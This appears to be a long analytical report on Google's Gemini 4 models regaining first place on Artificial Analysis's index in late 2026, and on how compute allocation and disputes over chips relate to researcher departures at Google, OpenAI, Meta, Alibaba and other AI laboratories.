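Kan and colleagues wrote that Google had quietly cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro. Later events support this. Hassabis mentioned Gemini 4 in his August memo, but neither he nor Pichai mentioned Gemini 3.5 Pro. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September, was the company's first proprietary model above its smaller Flash class in more than seven months, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models.

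Many outsiders thought Google had fallen too far behind to recover. Axios reported that Rohan Anil, a former Google engineer who had co-founded a start-up, wrote "it's so over". On 7 August, Kan and colleagues said that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again "have dropped to zero".

They blamed poor compute allocation, long contracts that promised chips to Gemini's competitors, and the loss of researchers, especially in reinforcement learning. They thought these problems came from a lack of conviction. Laboratories that expected AI to become extremely powerful were trying to get as much compute as they could, while Google was selling it.

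They also rejected the best case for a recovery, which was that the old arrangement was clearly not working and new leaders could start afresh, perhaps by buying a start-up with a strong research team. They thought Google's slow and cautious culture would survive any change of leaders. They did not expect Gemini 4 to reverse the decline either. In July they had told clients that Meta and SpaceX's AI laboratory would probably both overtake Google by the end of the year.

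### Four models in seven weeks

Artificial Analysis ranks models on its Intelligence Index. The current version combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis notes that the result may not apply to every use.

| Announced in 2026 | Model | Result on the index | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Selected users, then general release on 13 October |
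| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59, first place | Selected users |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | 61, third place | Public |

A fourth model, Hydrogen, also came out before Neon.

Carbon took first place 82 days after Kan and colleagues put the odds at zero. They can't easily object to the measure, because they used Artificial Analysis's data themselves to show that Gemini had fallen to eighth or ninth place by their count.

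Carbon led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by only one or two points, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026). It came first in four of the nine evaluations but did not lead in coding or knowledge work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Most people could not use it when it took the lead. Carbon had already lost the lead by 18 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were both ahead of Neon, which scored one point more than Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

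Kan and colleagues had put Google's chances at zero, which ruled out even a narrow three-week lead. If they had given Google a 10% chance, the lead would have been unlikely but consistent with their forecast. Their prediction about Meta and SpaceX was also failing in November, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had models ahead of Neon.

Part of their argument is still unsettled, because most of the TPU shipments to Anthropic that worried them had probably not happened yet when Carbon was released. If those sales do harm Gemini, the effect should be easier to see in later models.

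The scores in the table are not all on the same scale, because Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index on 27 October, the day before Carbon's release. Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the old version, but on the new one Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra at least 57. That gap of at least seven points came from the change of tests alone and is several times Carbon's lead, so a different choice of tests could easily have put another model first.

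### Employees' doubts about Argon

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the model as suited to real-world coding, office work and cyber defence. Bloomberg reported the same day that some employees who had tried it were disappointed. *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) includes a summary of the report. The employees said that Argon did well on benchmarks but less well in practice, and that it struggled with some coding tasks, particularly front-end design (the parts of a website or app that users see). They also thought its size might make it expensive to run.

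Two insiders saw signs of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to score well on tests at the expense of practical usefulness. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to say the model underperformed at coding.

Independent tests partly support Google. On Terminal Bench 4, a coding test, Argon scored 57%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above the Flash class, scored 4%. Three competing models did better, but the highest score was 64%, so Argon was no longer weak at coding in general.

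The employees' narrower complaint may still have been right. In a separate test of office work, Argon's analysis scored much better than its presentation of the results. That test does not measure front-end design, but presenting results and designing a front end both depend on making something that looks good and is easy to use.

Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the old version of the index but fell well behind it on the new one, which also gives some support to the suspicion of benchmaxxing. For the first time, most of the index uses private data, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the questions. Argon's drop could be the result of tuning to public tests, or the new tests could happen to suit GPT-6 Astra's strengths.

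Google's own figures are more favourable. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a summary of Kavukcuoglu's second launch post, reports that Google's software engineers submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents when they used Argon, and had to reverse nearly a third fewer changes. The figures cover Google's code, which may differ from the work that disappointed the other employees. Google also chose which results to include in the launch post.

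The worry about running costs was reasonable for a company short of chips. In the September tests, Argon produced about 62,000 tokens per task, more than twice as many as GPT-6 Astra. Unless each token takes less computing power to produce, the higher count leaves less capacity for other work.

Neon made some progress on this. At the same effort setting, it matched Carbon's score at less than half the standard price per task and produced tokens almost twice as fast. Google sets its own prices, so they are only a rough guide to how much compute a model uses. Neon also ranked first for presentation in the office-work test, so Google had improved on a weak point of Argon's within seven weeks.

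### Google's two explanations

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Argon scored above the steadily rising trend on Google's internal index of model capability. Google credited this mainly to more compute and organisational investment.

"Organisational investment" could mean more staff, more attention from senior managers or the merging of separate teams. If it includes merging teams, the phrase is the closest Google has come to saying publicly that concentrating its resources on Gemini worked. How much compute went into Argon, and where it came from, is not public.

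Google's October explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google Cloud had won the competition for chips. If Google's account is right, DeepMind had more compute for Argon even as Cloud kept growing. Some of that compute probably came from new hardware, since Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter, according to 虎嗅网. That exceeded the company's operating cash flow and left its free cash flow at about minus $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row. DeepMind could also have taken chips from its own research projects, as it reportedly did with Shazeer's in June.

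Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also addresses whether AI was speeding up the company's AI research. The report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", but it also found that AI had begun to automate some parts of the work, with people still involved.

In an interview with the Financial Times published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). AI systems were helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and fix errors. He did not say that the process ran by itself.

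Both explanations may be true. Automating parts of a project can help a lot without making the whole project much faster, because the slowest steps still limit its speed. For example, a long training run takes just as long however quickly AI writes the code for it. Also, the October report was about Argon, while Kavukcuoglu spoke after three more releases.

But a company wants its safety report to show that it has the risks of AI research under control, whereas its head of AI, interviewed after four launches, has more reason to emphasise how advanced the work has become. The October report is probably the better evidence on Argon, because it addressed the question directly and was less flattering to Google's technology.

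Even if Kavukcuoglu is right, compute allocation may have contributed. Brin had been pushing resources towards recursive self-improvement for months, and AI agents that run experiments need chips to run on as well as chips for the experiments.

### What the recovery says about concentrating compute

Google's recovery followed several changes close together, and the timing rules out some of them as explanations for Argon. The model came out 56 days after Kavukcuoglu's promotion. If its training run took about as long as the 90 days or more that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5, it began before the overhaul. Google also said in early August that it was already training Gemini 4. The new leadership structure could have affected later training and the decision to release the model, but probably not its basic design.

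The reported transfer of chips from Shazeer's project came at least 105 days before Argon's announcement. That was early enough for the London team to use the chips to pre-train the model, though no one has publicly reported that it did.

Earlier work by people who left probably helped too. Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals were all leading Gemini while Google was still choosing designs for its next models. After returning to Google, Shazeer led pre-training for a new generation of Gemini, according to 龙's article *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Gemini 4 may therefore include ideas that his teams tested before they lost compute.

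If a laboratory gets more chips and also gives its main model a larger share of them, it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 150 |
| Share for the main model | 40% | 60% |
| Compute for the main model | 40 | 90 |
| Compute for research experiments | 60 | 60 |

The main model gets 2.25 times as much compute as before, with a factor of 1.5 from new chips and another 1.5 from its larger share of the total. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 7%, as it did for design B in the earlier example, the loss falls by about 2.5%, half from each change. Someone who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the improvement came from new chips, a larger share of compute or a better design.

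In the last row of the table, researchers' share falls from 60% to 40%, but they have as much compute as before because the total has grown. They lose only the extra 30 units they would have received if the shares had stayed the same. A laboratory whose supply is growing quickly can therefore concentrate on one model without taking chips away from anyone. In the spring of 2026 Google's supply was not growing fast enough for that, so it had to cut some teams' compute to give more to others.

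Experiments can take a year or more to lead to better models, so Gemini 4 came too soon to show most of what Google may have lost by running fewer of them. Any lasting damage from the cuts is more likely to appear in Google's 2027 models, and even then it will be hard to distinguish from the effects of losing the researchers.

The Gemini 4 results are therefore good evidence against the claim that Google's compute allocation had ruined its chances. They are much weaker evidence that Google was right to take chips from any particular team, because it might have done as well or better if Shazeer's project had kept its share.

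### Shazeer at OpenAI

龙 reported in June that Shazeer's two main tasks at OpenAI would be exploring new architectures and developing the Transformer further. Little is publicly known about his work there since.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead of Google's best model in November, but that lead doesn't show how much Google lost when Shazeer left. He had announced his move only five months earlier, probably too little time for his group to test a new architecture and train a full model with it. He could have helped with smaller improvements to existing models, such as making them cheaper to serve.

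## Disputes over compute at other laboratories, 2023 to 2026

At other AI companies, too, teams have run short of chips and their leaders have left. Jan Leike complained publicly about compute when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. In 2026, colleagues of Lin Junyang challenged Alibaba's managers about compute on the day they learned he was leaving. Commentators have linked several other departures to compute, but on weaker evidence.

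### OpenAI's promise to its safety team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company warned that such systems could kill or enslave people. It promised that, over the following four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far would go to this work.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Leike. Both left within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

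A few days after the resignations, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised share, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

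OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and said OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones. As Kahn describes it, their reply did not address the complaint about compute.

One source said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave several possible interpretations. The table applies them to a hypothetical stock of 100,000 chips.

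| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |

A team planning its first year of experiments could therefore expect anything from 1,000 to 20,000 chips. A New Yorker investigation later found that the team got 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a second-hand summary. That is far too little under the first two readings but roughly on schedule under the last. Few people reading the announcement would have expected the team to wait three years for most of its chips, so OpenAI would have a weak defence if it argued that it had not yet broken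 its word when it closed the team after less than a year.

Keeping the promise would also have taken a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew, because it covered only compute secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold in the two years after the end of 2023. If the July 2023 stock was about as large as what OpenAI was running at the end of that year, 20% of it would have been little more than 1% of the total two years later. The share would have been largest at the start, when managers were turning down the team's requests.

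Five of the sources said that getting compute became harder after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to fire Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Both accounts can be true if the team was already short of compute and then lost its best advocate. Even an influential leader may not be enough to protect a team's compute, since Shazeer's team lost some while a co-lead of Gemini still led it.

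Kahn's sources wanted anonymity partly because they feared losing vested equity. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back that equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing the paperwork. While such terms were in force, anyone who left over compute had a financial reason to keep quiet, so a lack of public complaints from that period is weak evidence that employees were satisfied.

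### Meta's offer of chips to recruits

By the summer of 2025, Meta was using compute to attract researchers to a new AI laboratory. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told The Information that reports of huge signing bonuses were largely exaggerated and that people were overlooking other reasons to join. According to Windows Central, recruits had previously asked how large their area of responsibility would be, but the new ones wanted as few people as possible reporting to them "and the most GPUs", the chips most companies use to train AI. In the same interview, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Zuckerberg said that Meta's lead in compute per researcher helped it both recruit and do research.

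A company with more total compute can still have less for each researcher. In a hypothetical example, a company with 100,000 research chips and 100 researchers has 1,000 chips per researcher, while one with 300,000 chips and 1,000 researchers has only 300. A small new laboratory inside a rich company can therefore attract researchers by offering each of them a lot of compute. This advantage shrinks as the laboratory hires. Another 100 researchers would cut the first company's figure to 500 chips each unless it also bought more chips.

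The average is also a poor guide to what one researcher can do. A large test needs thousands of chips at once, far more than any individual's share, so researchers have to pool their chips or persuade a manager to set aside a block. The manager can refuse, even if a researcher joined because the average was high.

Meta hired at least 16 scientists and engineers who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Ten came from OpenAI, and Jack Rae, a technical lead for pre-training, came from Google. Meta offered these people both chips and a lot of money, so their decisions do not show which mattered more. Zuckerberg also had a reason to stress the chips, since a company would rather be known for good research conditions than for overpaying.

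The venture capitalist Deedy Das said that several researchers turned Meta down for jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). If Zuckerberg was right about Meta's compute per researcher, they gave up a better supply of chips, and in some cases probably more money. They may have done so for the colleagues, the quality of the existing models, or confidence in the plans of the company they chose.

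In October 2026 Clark and colleagues reported that venture capital firms had also begun advertising access to AI chips to attract start-ups.

### Jerry Tworek and OpenAI's research priorities

Mark Chen, the OpenAI research chief who later welcomed Shazeer, helps decide which ideas get compute. Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (December 2025) introduced him as the person who has to rank about 300 projects in a laboratory of 500 people. Even with a good ranking, most of those projects have to go without a large test in any given quarter.

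Press reports from early 2026 described OpenAI researchers outside the main product line struggling to get compute. The best-known departure from that period is Jerry Tworek's. He had joined in 2019, when the company had about 30 employees, and ran the team behind its reasoning models o1 and o3. He announced his exit on 5 January 2026, writing in his farewell message that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI" (The Decoder, *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*).

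Zeff's Wired report, *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*, cited sources who said OpenAI had sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in a dispute with Tworek over the direction of research. When chips are scarce, such a dispute usually also affects how compute is allocated, because the direction management prefers gets the large tests.

But more chips might not have kept Tworek at OpenAI. He explained his decision at length in Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said that competition for the best model pushes companies away from risky research, partly because they need to justify what they spend on chips. He also blamed two problems that extra compute would not have solved: organisation charts that kept teams apart, and pay so high that researchers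 avoided anything that might endanger their jobs.

Tworek, a senior researcher at OpenAI, lost an argument there about what to work on. One of his main interests was entirely new architectures. He thought the industry had committed itself to the Transformer six years earlier and had been scaling it up ever since. Five months after he left, OpenAI hired Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, to lead architecture research. OpenAI may have changed its priorities in between, or its leaders may have trusted Shazeer's ideas more than Tworek's.

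### The departures from Thinking Machines

Mira Murati left OpenAI and founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all members of its founding team, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Zoph had written *Switch Transformers* with Shazeer and William Fedus. Thinking Machines said it had dismissed Zoph, but OpenAI said it had been arranging the hiring for several weeks.

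Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, suggested that access to compute may have been a significant factor in the departures. A young laboratory often has few customers, so it can use most of its chips for research. But it may struggle to get enough chips, because Nvidia prioritizes companies that place huge orders.

This argument is reasonable for start-ups in general, but nobody quoted in the article applied it to these three. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with people at Thinking Machines said the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". That person also described frustration about the lack of clear product plans, though this had eased recently. At OpenAI, Zoph was to report to Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, and the other two were to report to Zoph. Researchers who wanted chips for long-term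 experiments would more naturally have joined Chen's side of the company. On this evidence, the case does not belong among the disputes over compute.

### Alibaba's researchers and its cloud customers

The closest parallel to Google is Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen AI models and rents out computing power through its cloud business. Lin Junyang had led Qwen's technical development since 2022. He submitted his resignation on 3 March 2026 and announced it on X that night. At noon the next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and other managers met the staff at an emergency meeting.

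Cheng reports in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* that some employees asked why outside customers, including start-ups, could easily buy compute from Alibaba Cloud when internal teams were short of it. Two months later The Star carried Bloomberg's report of a similar complaint at Google. Dean and his co-founders at Discovery Loop have since left Google's internal teams and become Google Cloud customers.

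Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, told the meeting that the Qwen team had long worked with limited resources. He attributed the difference between internal and external access to historical factors and said a broader plan was in preparation, but gave no details. Wu apologised for communicating poorly about compute limits, according to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?*. The next day he approved Lin's resignation and formed a group of executives to coordinate resources for the company's main models, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026).

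Alibaba's managers acknowledged the shortage in front of their staff, so it is better established than most shortages at American laboratories. Several Qwen employees had also told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that limited computing capacity was slowing work on new models. Qwen's core team had just over 100 people, while the equivalent group at ByteDance, a competitor, reportedly had nearly 2,000.

It is less clear that the shortage made Lin leave, because Cheng attributes the complaints about compute to Lin's colleagues. Lin also had other reasons to be unhappy. Since 2025 he had wanted to bring the teams for language, images, video and code closer together. Alibaba was instead planning to split Qwen into separate units for pre-training, post-training and other functions, and merge them with other teams. Many employees expected Hao Zhou, a recruit from Google DeepMind, to take over post-training.

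*Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) gives another explanation for Lin's departure. Alibaba set different teams to work on the same important project, and a source said Lin had been competing with a group under the AI scholar Steven Hoi. Competing teams also need chips for overlapping work. Google was reportedly trying to reduce this kind of duplication when it moved chips from Shazeer's project to London. Both rivalry and consolidation can leave a team leader feeling that the company has backed someone else.

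The companies differed most in how much they would do to get a star back. Google made a very expensive deal in 2024 to bring Shazeer back. When Alibaba's staff asked whether Lin could return, the head of human resources said the company would not put anyone on a pedestal or make exceptions at any cost. One investor thought Qwen could fall six months to a year behind if the whole group left.

### Closed products and protests over safety

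OpenAI reassigned compute on a much larger scale when it closed its video app, Sora, in the spring of 2026. Field (2026) wrote in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that the app seemed to use a huge amount of compute without earning enough to justify it, and industry sources said it trailed competing video models. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, announced his departure a few weeks later, on 17 April, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI for Science, left the same day.

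The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* connects these exits to the company's decision to drop its "side quests" and focus on business customers. None of these accounts says that Peebles left over access to chips. When a company closes a product, the person leading it loses the chips, the users and the reason for the job together, so his case shows little about the effect of losing compute alone.

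Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and publicly criticised the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes the dispute as one over safety and does not connect it to compute.

### Broken promises, cuts and better offers

A researcher may leave a company because it broke a promise of compute, because it withdrew chips the researcher already had, or because a rival offered more. A simple model with invented numbers shows why these have different effects. In the model, a researcher values a job by the number of chips promised multiplied by the probability of getting them.

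| Situation | Current employer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 × 90% = 900 | 1,200 × 70% = 840 |
| Employer breaks a promise and loses trust | 1,000 × 60% = 600 | 840 |
| Employer withdraws 400 chips | 600 × 90% = 540 | 840 |
| Rival improves its offer | 900 | 1,500 × 70% = 1,050 |

At the start, the researcher stays even though the rival promises more, because the current employer is more reliable. Any one of the three changes makes the rival more attractive, but the number of chips needed to win the researcher back differs. After the withdrawal, the employer has to restore about 330 of the 400 chips. To match the rival's better offer, it has to raise its own to about 1,170. After the broken promise, it has to promise 1,400, because the researcher now discounts its promises.

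The categories overlap in practice. A sudden cut can also damage trust, particularly if the researcher expected to keep the chips until the project ended. A company can limit the damage by stating in advance when it may take chips back and for how long. The model also leaves out pay, colleagues and influence, which seem to have mattered in most of the cases above.

Superalignment is the only one of these cases with a published promise, so outsiders can compare what the team received with what OpenAI promised. Shazeer's case looks more like a withdrawal of compute. There is no published report that Google guaranteed him a fixed amount in 2024, although he may have received private assurances. If he did, the cut was also a broken promise, and returning the chips might not have repaired the relationship.

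Before Shazeer joined, OpenAI had failed to give its Superalignment team the compute it had promised. If compute was his main concern, he had good reason to ask for specific terms. But he may have thought that the Superalignment case did not apply to him, because architecture research contributes more directly to the models OpenAI sells.

### Why safety teams are easier to cut

A team that improves a model's coding can point to new customers, and an architecture team can point to lower running costs. Safety researchers rarely have such an easy case for compute, since the result of their success may be an accident that never happens or a warning that delays a product. Superalignment had an even harder case because it was studying systems that did not yet exist.

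In a quarterly review, such a team tends to lose to projects that can help the next release. Reserving a share of compute for the team is meant to prevent this by taking the decision out of the review. That works only if the company specifies which chips the team will get and when, and if someone outside the competing teams can check that the promise is kept. OpenAI announced a percentage and a period but apparently no schedule, and the executives who decided on the team's requests were also responsible for the rest of the company's research and technology.

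There are reasonable arguments against a fixed share. Twenty per cent is a lot of compute for about 25 people, and they might not have found enough useful experiments for it in the first year. Safety work built into each model's development can also protect users sooner than a separate team working on distant risks, and Altman and Brockman favoured more of this built-in work in their reply to Leike. Neither argument explains why OpenAI announced a figure and then routinely refused requests from a team that had far less.

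Altman's later comments suggest that his priorities had moved away from the team's original purpose. He told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, Tech Brew reported. He said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

By 2026 safety researchers had gained a different kind of leverage. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives now had to put safety first and accept regulation if they wanted to keep their best researchers. If that is right, a company that gives its safety team too few chips also risks losing people who work on its products. This leverage has limits. OpenAI dismissed three employees at the start of October 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, and Curi took the dismissals as a signal of how much dissent the company would tolerate.

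### What surveys and staff figures can show

The best-known evidence beyond these prominent cases is *The Main Resource is the Human*, a 2023 survey by Musser, Gelles and colleagues for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They asked more than 400 AI researchers what held back their work and found that a lack of talent was a more common constraint than a lack of compute.

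That result is only partly useful for a frontier laboratory in 2026. Most AI researchers do not work at one, and many can do good research with a small number of chips. The survey also came before the shortage that made Google's researchers queue. Its questions were about obstacles to research rather than reasons for changing jobs, and someone annoyed for years by a lack of chips can still leave for more money.

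The finding about talent has probably become more true of the companies themselves. Curi describes the best researchers as "in extraordinarily short supply", with the most sought-after receiving pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But a laboratory that is short of researchers can also have too few chips for the ones it employs, and a star researcher may find that compute is the main thing missing from the job. Meta's offer of compute per researcher makes sense in this situation.

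Figures on departures do not record motives. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former researcher's statement that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left. Those staff had seen a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, disputes over safety and the closure of a major team, so the total cannot be attributed to compute. The Next Web counted only 2 of OpenAI's 11 co-founders still at the company in April 2026, but the other nine had left over a period of years and for many reasons. In Zeki Data's figures for DeepMind, Meta was one of the main destinations for people who left, which is equally consistent with attractive offers of chips or of money.

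None of this evidence isolates compute as a cause of leaving. A better study would use a laboratory's internal records to find teams that lost chips for reasons unrelated to their performance, such as a delayed data centre. It would compare how many people left those teams over the following months with how many left similar teams that kept their chips.

Even that would be difficult, because laboratories are small. Suppose 10% of researchers normally leave within six months, and a cut in compute doubles this to 20%. By a standard formula, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about

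n ≈ 7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

people in each group. That is nearly 400 altogether, or about four fifths of a 500-person laboratory like OpenAI's. Since whole teams lose compute together and colleagues often leave together, the real number would be higher still. A single company could easily miss a doubling of its departure rate in its own data, and an outside researcher would need several competing laboratories to share confidential records.
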